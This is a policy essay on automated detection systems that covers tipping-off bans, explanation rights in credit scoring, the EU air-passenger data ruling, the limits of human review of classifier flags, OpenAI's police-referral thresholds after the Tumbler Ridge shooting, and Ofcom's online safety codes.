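A bank that tells a customer it has reported them for money laundering gives them time to move the money or destroy records. Many countries therefore ban *tipping off*. In the UK, section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for staff at banks and other regulated firms to reveal that someone has made a suspicion report, if doing so is likely to harm an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Unlike section 333A, the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive also bans telling customers that the bank is analysing their activity for money laundering.

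Article 23 of the GDPR lets legislatures reconcile such a ban with a duty to give reasons by restricting a person's right to information, as long as the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of the right. The bank can still ask an innocent customer where a large deposit came from, and the customer can send proof of a house sale. But the customer may never learn that a report exists, and so cannot correct it.

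Secrecy also tends to spread beyond the people under suspicion. If a bank gave full reasons to everyone except the customers it had reported, a vague letter would warn those customers. The bank can avoid this by also sending vague letters to customers it has not reported, but then the ban on tipping off suspects leaves many other people without full reasons.

People can also use explanations to evade detection. Rudin doubts this objection, arguing that a well-designed measure should be safe to publish because people can improve their result only by improving what it measures. For example, someone who pays off debt to raise a credit score becomes a better borrower. But a fraudster who learns that a bank checks payments above £5,000 can split a £5,200 payment into two of £2,600 and steal the same amount. Publication is therefore safer when a system directly measures what it is meant to assess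 than when it relies on a sign that offenders can easily change.

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has argued that even whether it uses AI can be too sensitive to confirm. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a tax adviser, made a freedom of information request about HMRC's use of AI in handling claims for research and development tax relief. HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it. It later refused to say whether it held any, arguing that an answer could harm tax collection. The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, sided with HMRC.

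In *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal disagreed and ordered HMRC to confirm or deny that it held the information. The tribunal considered the risks unproven and thought the Commissioner had given too little weight to the benefits of openness. It also thought secrecy could lead taxpayers who suspect that AI is judging their claims to lose trust in the process and give up legitimate claims. A fraudster who knew that HMRC uses AI would still not know which claims the AI flags, so HMRC had a weaker case for secrecy than it would have for a list of warning signs or a threshold.

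### A secret formula and a €10 phone contract

Companies also resist explaining their models because they want to protect commercial secrets. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that certain social and demographic data carried equal weight, but said that trade secrets prevented it from telling her more. Yet the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good, according to the Austrian court that referred the case.

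An expert appointed by that court said the agency should disclose the personal data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted it to disclose scores the same method had produced over the surrounding 12 months, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

The EU Court instead ruled that the agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a way that let her understand which of her data it had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be enough. A company that believes the required information contains a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or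 a court, which weighs the competing rights and interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reported. Austria could not keep a rule that generally decided this in the company's favour in advance.

The ruling lets credit agencies keep a complex model if they can accurately work out how it used a person's data. The kind of explanation the Court suggested, such as telling a borrower that €1,000 less debt would have changed the result, may encourage them to repay a loan. It would be riskier in fraud detection, because telling a money launderer that a payment €1,000 smaller would have gone through shows them how to avoid the check.

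### Different explanations for different people

Many of these conflicts become easier to manage if the company gives different people different amounts of detail. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, recommend starting with who will use an explanation and what they need to do with it. For a bank that stops a suspicious payment, this might mean:

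| Recipient | What they need | What the bank might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Which payment it stopped and what evidence could release it | The threshold, the warning signs and any suspicion report |
| Reviewer at the bank | The evidence for and against the flag, including any missing information | Details of unrelated customers |
| Regulator | How the model works, its error rates and records of individual decisions | Nothing the regulator needs for its investigation |

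One participant in Evite and colleagues' interviews similarly varied the explanation by audience. The end user might hear only that a balance was too low, while developers and auditors could trace the decision back through more technical stages. The GDPR already gives data protection authorities access to all the information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy.

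A shorter explanation still has to be true. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, argue that the user of a service robot may need only a plausible account of its behaviour, but that compliance and accident investigations require the system's actual reasons. A bank customer who wants to appeal is closer to the investigator's position. If the bank stopped the payment because of the recipient's account, a plausible but false explanation about the customer's income would lead the customer to appeal on the wrong grounds. The bank would do better to say that it had concerns about the payment and couldn't give details.

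Under this arrangement, customers must also trust the regulator to examine what they cannot see. This works only if the regulator does examine it, has staff who understand the model, and can tell when a company has designed an explanation to mislead.

### The EU ruling on air-passenger data

The EU's highest court has applied many of these ideas to a detection system used by the police. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send national authorities their *passenger name records* (PNR), which include travel dates, contact details and payment information. Software compares the records with police databases and with criteria the authorities set in advance, such as an unusual route combined with a certain way of paying. A human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU court whether the directive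 itself was valid.

The Court had figures from a European Commission review showing that automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and that, after staff checks, the authorities passed on 0.11% of all passengers for further action. The Court noted that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. The true share of false positives was probably higher, because passing a name to the police does not prove that the person has done anything wrong.

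The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) upheld the directive but limited the powers it gives to what is strictly necessary. The Court accepted that the system had identified some dangerous passengers, but held that its suitability depended essentially on staff checking the results properly. It also barred countries from applying the system to all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), from the digital rights network EDRi, called the decision to uphold the directive regrettable.

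The Court ruled out self-learning systems for assessing passengers against the criteria. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which excludes systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* traces this limit to the Advocate General, the Court's independent legal adviser in the case. The Court added that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the officer has little basis for reviewing the flag, and the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court, particularly if they suspect discrimination.

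How much machine learning this excludes is debatable. According to IEU Monitoring's summary, the ruling excludes systems that can modify the assessment process "without human intervention or review". On a narrow reading, an authority could train a model, have people approve it and then stop it from changing. But a fixed neural network can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning, so the Court's concerns about officers and passengers would still apply. An authority could more safely use machine learning to suggest criteria that people then examine, write down and adopt. The Court did not have to decide how many more offenders a self-learning system might catch, so the ruling does not show how much this safeguard reduces detection.

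The judges also said that the criteria must be specific, must not discriminate, even indirectly, and must take account of facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt. Countries must give the staff who check each match clear rules for deciding whether it really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and must keep records so that others can check the decision later. Where the person and the software disagree, the authorities should prefer the person's conclusion. These requirements protect passengers only if staff catch the software's mistakes.

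Finally, the Court held that authorities do not have to show a passenger the criteria or the program while handling the case, but the passenger must be able to understand enough about how they work to decide whether to go to court. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the program operates. The passenger must have the same opportunity, except where state security is at risk.

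## Does required human review restrain a detection system?

The EU Court's ruling on air-passenger data relies on staff to correct the software, and the figures before the Court suggest that staff rejected about four in five of its flags in 2019. Rejecting that many flags clearly restrains a system, although the figures don't show whether staff rejected the right ones. Reviewers with too little time or authority may reject almost no flags.

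### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

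Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" on every result, because the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test in statute, treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

In December 2023, the EU Court ruled against another way of avoiding the article, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time a consumer's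 score was too low. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells fraud scores could be making the decision itself if its client banks block nearly every payment it flags.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, lists what an overseer must be able to do: understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and justice, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, they will not cover many detection systems, because the Act's high-risk list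 omits ordinary content moderation, and its entry on credit scoring exempts financial fraud detection.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two articles by what happens if the person does nothing. A moderator is a "gate" if the platform can't remove a post until they approve, and a "switch" if the software removes the post unless they step in. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a gate, while Article 14 requires someone who can intervene effectively, even if the system would run without them.

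Human review doesn't guarantee restraint, whether it happens before or after a removal. A moderator who must approve every removal can block any of them, but with five seconds for each has little time to judge. A supervisor who audits last week's removals can improve next week's but is too late to prevent the ones already made. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that a regulator can see whether a company assigned and trained an overseer but can't easily tell whether that person can catch mistakes.

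### How many reviewers the example needs

The platform in the earlier example handles 10 million items a day, of which 1,000 are illegal. Its strict setting produces about 10,800 flags a day and its loose setting about 101,000. A reviewer who spends one minute on each flag and works six hours a day can examine 360. The platform therefore needs about 30 reviewers on duty each day at the strict setting and 280 at the loose one. If reviewers work five days a week, it would have to employ about 42 or 390, before allowing for holidays.

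Suppose that reviewers correctly confirm 90% of the illegal items they see and wrongly confirm 10% of the lawful ones. Each day, the platform would then get these results:

| | Strict, no review | Strict, reviewed | Loose, no review | Loose, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal items removed | 800 | 720 | 950 | 855 |
| Lawful items removed | about 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |
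| Reviewers on duty | 0 | 30 | 0 | 280 |

At the strict setting, review saves about 9,000 lawful posts a day and lets 80 illegal ones through. Review can also help a platform comply with an effectiveness mandate. If a regulator requires more than 800 illegal items to be removed, the platform can use the loose setting with review and remove 855, while removing no more lawful posts than the strict setting does without review. But each extra illegal item that the loose setting flags comes with 600 wrong flags, which take about ten hours to examine.

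If the platform moves to the loose setting and keeps its 30 reviewers, each flag gets about six seconds. Reviewers also see fewer correct flags. At the strict setting a reviewer sees about 27 illegal items among 360 flags, and at the loose setting only three or four. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers who rarely see a correct flag might similarly start to dismiss correct ones, so at the loose setting they may confirm less than the assumed 90% of illegal items.

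### When the deadline is one hour

Deadlines make staffing harder because flags don't arrive evenly. If 4,500 flags arrive in one hour after a terrorist attack, a platform that must deal with them within the hour needs 75 reviewers on duty. With 24 hours to respond, 13 reviewers could clear them in one shift each. A platform that can't keep dozens of people on standby will be tempted to remove first and review later.

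The best-known deadline, in the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, gives a platform one hour to remove material, but only after a national authority orders its removal. An official has therefore already examined the post, and the hour doesn't start if the order contains obvious errors or lacks necessary information. However, the platform has little time to dispute the official's judgement, and a successful legal challenge restores the post only after it has been taken down. If a platform searches for terrorist content itself using automated tools, the regulation requires safeguards such as human oversight and verification.

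In February 2026, India shortened its deadline from 36 hours to three for removing content after a court order or government notice. Three hours may be enough to read a post but not to hear from the person who wrote it or get advice on a difficult legal question.

Canada's proposed online safety law, Bill C-34, would give social media services 24 hours to block intimate images shared without consent and content that sexually victimises a child, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The 24 hours would start when the service identified the content or a user flagged it, so no official would have checked it first. The service would also have to let both the poster and the person who complained make their case.

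### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Even with enough time, reviewers help only if they can tell the machine's correct flags from its wrong ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as reviewing a flag does.

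The effect of combining human and AI judgment depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%, because people overruled the AI when it was right. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who were good at the task also seemed to know when to ignore the AI.

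This complicates the case for review mandates because AI systems have improved since the experiments, which date from 2020 to mid-2023. Meta now reports that AI makes fewer errors than its human reviewers on some kinds of content. Adding a weaker reviewer to a stronger classifier could lower overall accuracy. A safeguard mandate may still be worth that loss if the reviewer mainly prevents wrongful removals, since overall accuracy gives equal weight to a wrongly deleted post and a missed illegal one.

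Reviewers seem particularly poor at catching discrimination. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their decisions were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. A reviewer who sees one application at a time also has little chance of noticing that a system consistently marks women down, which an auditor can find much more easily by comparing thousands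 of results.

Medical experts make similar mistakes despite their training. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure is a share of their errors, not of all cases, and they may have made fewer errors overall with the AI's help.

Checking everything may be a poor use of reviewers' attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. A platform could similarly give clear-cut flags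 less time and doubtful ones more. It could not skip the clear-cut ones where Article 22 applies, because those decisions would then be fully automated.

Field evidence is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores the risk to each child. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard from the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence to check the score against. A moderator who sees only the post and the classifier's score has much less evidence.

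### Green's case against relying on review

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that review requirements can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. An agency can still cite the reviewer to justify adopting a flawed tool that it could not otherwise defend. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the software's supplier can blame the employee who approved the result, even though that employee had the least control over the tool.

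Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that an algorithm suits the decision at all and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it.

One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which an employer can change. Faas and colleagues draw on work by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can take away) and the intention to do the job properly. The Allegheny staff met more of these requirements than a moderator with six seconds per flag. Article 14 also explicitly requires several of them, so Green's criticism applies more strongly to rules that only require a person to be present.

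Another reply is that people have reasons to want a human reviewer even if review doesn't improve average accuracy. A customer whose payment the bank has stopped may have a contract that explains the payment, and somebody must be able to read the contract and release the money. Green's proposal would still allow this, but an agency couldn't count the reviewer as a safeguard until it had tested whether reviewers in that job catch mistakes. An agency can run that test even where the law requires review, and the evidence from Allegheny and the Joint Research Centre differs too much for it to assume the result.

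### What OpenAI's reviewers saw before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, DW reported. Eleven days after the attack, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

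An automated system had flagged the account and OpenAI had sent it to human reviewers. According to The Decoder, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. Management decided against it. A spokesperson said the conversations had not met the company's threshold of "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning.

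British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that the review team recommended telling the police and the company's leaders refused. No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI has declined to give the province the conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether the decision was reasonable given what staff knew in June 2025. If the allegation is true, the reviewers could recognise a danger but lacked the authority to act on it.

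Human review restrained the system in this case by keeping an automated flag from becoming a police report. Reviewers apply a threshold, as classifiers do, and OpenAI's was high enough that it did not report a user who later killed eight people. Banning her account was a weak substitute for a report, because she opened a second one that OpenAI found only after the police had released her name.

OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the story became public, and O'Leary wrote that under the new ones it would refer the June 2025 account. The company no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it can treat a threat as credible and imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds.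 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Trained staff assess each automated flag alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate it. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation, and OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

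Canada's federal government has proposed rules for this decision in Bill C-34, which would require chatbot services to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt someone, and to direct the user to human support. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force. Services would also have to describe how they escalate serious risks to the police and publish how often they do so, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. British Columbia wants to go further and has asked the federal government to amend the criminal law to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, September 2026).

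### How readily should a chatbot company call the police?

In its lawsuit, British Columbia makes the case for more referrals: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". A call is a small burden compared with eight deaths, and police can check things that OpenAI can't, such as whether a user owns a gun. A call would have given police the chance to act, but it might not have been enough, because they would still have had to decide what to do with a report about conversations in which OpenAI had found no imminent plan.

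A Florida case shows how a referral can help. In *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed USA Today's account of a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police visited the woman. She had saved many of his harassing messages, which gave investigators evidence beyond his ChatGPT conversations. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written death threats, and received eight years' probation.

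The outcome of a Brazilian case is less clear. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed OpenAI's information to Brazil, where the authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. He may have been dangerous, but his lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only what he had typed. The police in Florida also received only the user's side of the conversation. Without ChatGPT's replies, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a user was making a plan, writing fiction or responding to something the chatbot had suggested.

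Rare harms make the choice of threshold difficult here too. If people regard a missed attack as 1,000 times as bad as a wrong referral, then under the break-even rule for setting thresholds, OpenAI should report any user with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking someone. Of every 1,000 users at that threshold, about 999 would never have attacked anyone. Some of them would be people in distress, for whom armed police at the door could be dangerous. Unlike a ban, a police visit can't be reversed on appeal.

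Penalties could push companies towards such a low threshold. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will distort chatbot companies' incentives. The government replies that the bill would not require services to monitor all harmful content proactively and that the regulator must consider freedom of expression. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill's constitutional effects, *Bill C-34* (2026), also notes that a law authorising searches must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. But a company that can be fined for missing a threat, and not for sending a needless report, still has a reason to send the report.

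Human review reduces privacy, because someone has to read the conversation. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and violent thoughts they would never act on, and some may stop seeking help if they expect a stranger to read what they write. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were also reading users' prompts, some with sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. For a user whose conversation was harmless, a more accurate classifier protects privacy better than a larger review team, because it sends fewer innocent conversations to reviewers.

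OpenAI may need a larger review team anyway. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. If OpenAI lowers its automated threshold without adding staff, genuine threats could wait longer for review behind more false alarms.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-abuse reports for the first half of the year. US law requires companies to report apparent child-abuse material, and a reviewer can often recognise it on sight, whereas a violence referral depends on a prediction about what someone will do. (For child-abuse reports, whether an employee viewed the file first can also affect whether US police need a warrant to open it.)

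OpenAI says its violence referrals are helping to disrupt plots. Rijo points out that the company has not said how many led to arrests, how many concerned a specific person, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to including those figures. Bill C-34 would make the number of notifications public, but a regulator judging whether the new threshold is too low would also need to know how many of the people reported had posed a real threat and what happened to the rest.

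## How has the conflict played out in online content moderation?

The UK and the EU both want platforms to remove illegal posts and leave lawful ones alone, but they protect users at different stages. The UK recommends that platforms search for certain illegal material and requires them to consider users' freedom of expression when they decide how to search. The EU bars governments from ordering a general search and gives users detailed rights to challenge a removal. It is hard to measure how much either approach changes what platforms remove. Some of the most useful figures come from changes that YouTube made in 2020 and Meta made in 2025 without an order from a regulator.

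### The Online Safety Act's paired duties

Section 10 of the UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes terrorism, child abuse and fraud. They must also use systems designed to minimise how long such content stays up. When they choose these measures, section 22 requires them to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression within the law and to protecting users from breaches of privacy law. Platforms must also give users a way to complain if their posts are taken down.

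These duties differ in strength, because section 10 sets a result that the platform's measures should aim for, while section 22 only requires the platform to give expression and privacy particular weight. A platform that seriously considered free expression and then removed many lawful posts could argue that it had complied. Failures to remove illegal posts are also easier to detect, because a journalist or regulator can find a post that stays up, but often only the author knows that a lawful post has been removed.

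Under section 49, a platform that adopts the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as complying with section 10. It also counts as complying with section 22 if it adopts the measures' safeguards for expression and privacy. If a platform follows the codes, its users therefore get roughly the protection that Ofcom has written into the codes.

Schedule 4 of the Act also bars Ofcom's codes from recommending technology that analyses private communications, so the new measure on unknown child-abuse images covers only public posts. Ofcom said in November 2026 that it had no power to regulate people's devices, so it could not require phones to scan messages before encrypting them. Martin reported that the new rules do not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but that high costs or the need to redesign a product do not on their own excuse a platform.

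Protecting private messages can lead platforms to rely on weaker evidence. For encrypted chats, Ofcom's revised guidance lets a platform judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms backed by a British police report. Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". The platform does not read anyone's messages, but its decision could affect members who never shared anything illegal.

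### What Ofcom decided in November 2026

The government put Ofcom's changes before Parliament on 16 November 2026. DCMS, the department responsible for media, lists amendments to four existing codes and a new code on proactive technology for "unknown content" in *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). In *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the minister, Murray (2026), told Parliament that Ofcom may issue the codes if neither House objects within 40 days, and that they take effect 21 days after that.

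Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) sets out the decisions. Together with a measure on intimate images from May 2026, they treat different kinds of material quite differently:

| Material | What Ofcom recommends | How a platform could still wrong a lawful user |
|---|---|---|
| Known child-abuse images | Hash matching, now on more services, including pornography sites | Someone added an innocent picture to the list |
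| New child-abuse images | Technology that can recognise them | The classifier mistakes a family photograph for abuse |
| Known terrorist material | Hash matching | The clip appears in a news report |
| Known intimate images shared without consent | Hash matching | Someone listed a picture that is not an intimate image |
| Suspected illegal posts in children's feeds | Keep them out while the platform assesses them | A lawful post about suicide or war loses part of its audience |
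| Fraud | No automatic detection for now | |

Hash matching recognises a picture but doesn't establish that posting it is illegal. This rarely matters for child-abuse images, because almost any copy on a public platform is illegal, whoever posts it. But a journalist may lawfully show part of a terrorist video. The very low false-match rate of tools such as PhotoDNA is therefore little help in estimating how often a terrorism filter would remove lawful posts. That depends on how many people share the material to report on or condemn it, and on whether a reviewer looks at the context.

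Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) asks platforms to use a list of image fingerprints at least as good as the one run by StopNCII.org. A person who fears that someone will share their intimate picture can create its fingerprint on their own phone, so the picture never leaves the phone. This spares victims from showing the image to a stranger, but it also prevents the list's operator from checking what the image shows. Open Rights Group's *OFCOM FILE SCANNING* (2025) objected that the lack of verification created a high risk of abuse. Someone could, for example, list an embarrassing but lawful photograph of a politician. A platform can catch this if a person looks at each match before removing it, but genuine victims then lose some privacy.

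For children's feeds, Ofcom chose a milder measure, which keeps posts the platform suspects are illegal out of recommendations but lets them stay online. Under the break-even rule for setting thresholds, an operator can reasonably act on weaker evidence when a mistake does less damage. The 2025 draft, as Smith described it, would have kept suspect posts out of recommender feeds generally, so a wrongly suspected lawful post also stands to lose less of its audience under the final version.

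Ofcom has dropped two proposals on fraud. It left a plan for keyword matching out of its first code in December 2024, then dropped a second proposal in November 2026. Fraud is hard for a classifier to detect because honest and dishonest investment adverts may use the same words. The 2025 draft also covered grooming and the encouragement of suicide, where much can depend on who is speaking and why.

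### Is "appropriate" precise enough to be law?

The 2025 draft called for an "appropriate" balance between precision and recall, and for human review of "an appropriate proportion" of what the technology detected. These two decisions largely determine how many lawful posts a platform removes. The draft added that review effort should be proportionate to the technology's accuracy and that reviewers should check likely false positives first.

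Two platforms could take all this into account and treat their users very differently. In the earlier example, having people review every flag at the strict setting cuts wrongful removals from about 10,000 a day to about 1,000. If people review only a random tenth of the flags and the software removes the rest, the figure is about 9,100. Reviewing the most doubtful flags first would lower that figure. The draft did not specify whether either result was acceptable.

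In the SCL article, Smith argues that this is a legal defect as well as a practical one. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction on expression must be "prescribed by law" before a court considers whether it is proportionate. Smith relies on two judgments by Lord Sumption in the UK Supreme Court, *Catt* and *Gallagher*. A law can state principles instead of detailed rules, but people must be able to predict how those principles will apply, with expert advice if necessary. The law must not give discretion so broad that its scope depends on "the will of those who apply it".

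Courts usually apply this test to the powers of public officials. Smith extends it to platforms because the Act requires them to decide which posts are illegal. On this argument, a rule that set a very high cap on false positives could pass the legality test but fail as disproportionate. The draft would fail the legality test because nobody could say how much lawful speech it allowed platforms to remove.

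Smith also finds a gap between the grounds for flagging a post and the grounds for removing it. Under the draft, a flag gave a platform "reason to suspect" that a post was illegal. Section 192 of the Act requires more. A platform should treat a post as illegal only if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the person's state of mind. The platform therefore had to review a flagged post before deciding, but people had to review only some of the flagged posts, so a second automated system could apparently review the rest. The code let platforms set their own accuracy targets for moderation.

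Ofcom defended the flexibility in its draft guidance, explaining that the right balance between precision and recall depends on the harm, the level of risk and the service. One platform might aim for high recall and use more human review to find the mistakes, while another might prefer high precision to protect its users' rights. A platform that could not reduce consistently high false positives could conclude that the technology did not meet the criteria. Ofcom judged the interference with expression proportionate overall, given the severity of the harms and the other safeguards. Smith replies that nobody can reach that conclusion without knowing how much error the measure allows.

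Ofcom's reasons for not setting a single limit on false positives for every service don't rule out requiring each service to set and publish its own. The code already told platforms to "set and record" targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation. A published limit would give a court something to assess and let users compare platforms. It would only partly answer Smith, because a user who knows that a platform wrongly removes one lawful post in 1,000 still can't tell whether their next post will be wrongly removed.

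Ofcom also avoided much of Smith's argument about missing context by limiting the new technology to images of child abuse, because a platform rarely needs to know a poster's intentions to recognise abuse in an image. The objection to vagueness still applies to the extent that the new code leaves each platform to choose its own balance, and it will matter more if Ofcom extends detection to fraud or suicide in 2027.

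### Too much moderation and too little

Ofcom has seen signs of both too much moderation and too little. According to a year-end review by the law firm Slaughter and May, the regulator was concerned that "over moderation" was keeping children from some harmless content, and it planned to raise this with the companies involved. It also had evidence that illegal hate speech and terrorist content persisted on social media, and it began a detailed review of one platform's moderation systems.

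These findings are compatible. A platform can block too many posts about mental health because it is worried about its duties to children, while a separate, weaker system misses extremist videos. A poor classifier can also make many errors of both kinds. But concerns about over-moderation don't measure the false positive rate, so they can't show whether the platforms had chosen a bad threshold or needed a better system.

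Smith (2026) writes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that the Act satisfies nobody three years after it passed. Its supporters think Ofcom has been too slow and cautious. Its critics complain of "baked-in over-removal" and of chilling effects on small, low-risk forums.

Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that its legal duties limit how fast it can act, because it has to consult, rely on robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond to its decisions. Smith thinks these constraints have to come with such wide regulatory powers. Ofcom proposed the measure on new child-abuse images in June 2025, for example, and it should take effect in February 2027, about 20 months later. Safeguards can thus delay an effectiveness mandate before any platform has to choose a threshold, and abuse images that the technology could have found may circulate in the meantime.

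### The EU protects users mainly after a removal

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bans general monitoring but still allows courts to order narrower searches. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (C-18/18), the EU Court ruled in 2019 that a national court could order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent in content to one already held to be defamatory. The wording could differ slightly, but not so much that Facebook would have to judge for itself whether a post was unlawful.

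Hash matching fits that condition much better than a classifier does, because it can find copies of a picture that a court has already judged, while a classifier for new material has to assess pictures that nobody has judged. An EU government would probably struggle to impose Ofcom's measure for unknown images under the DSA, although separate EU legislation could create different rules.

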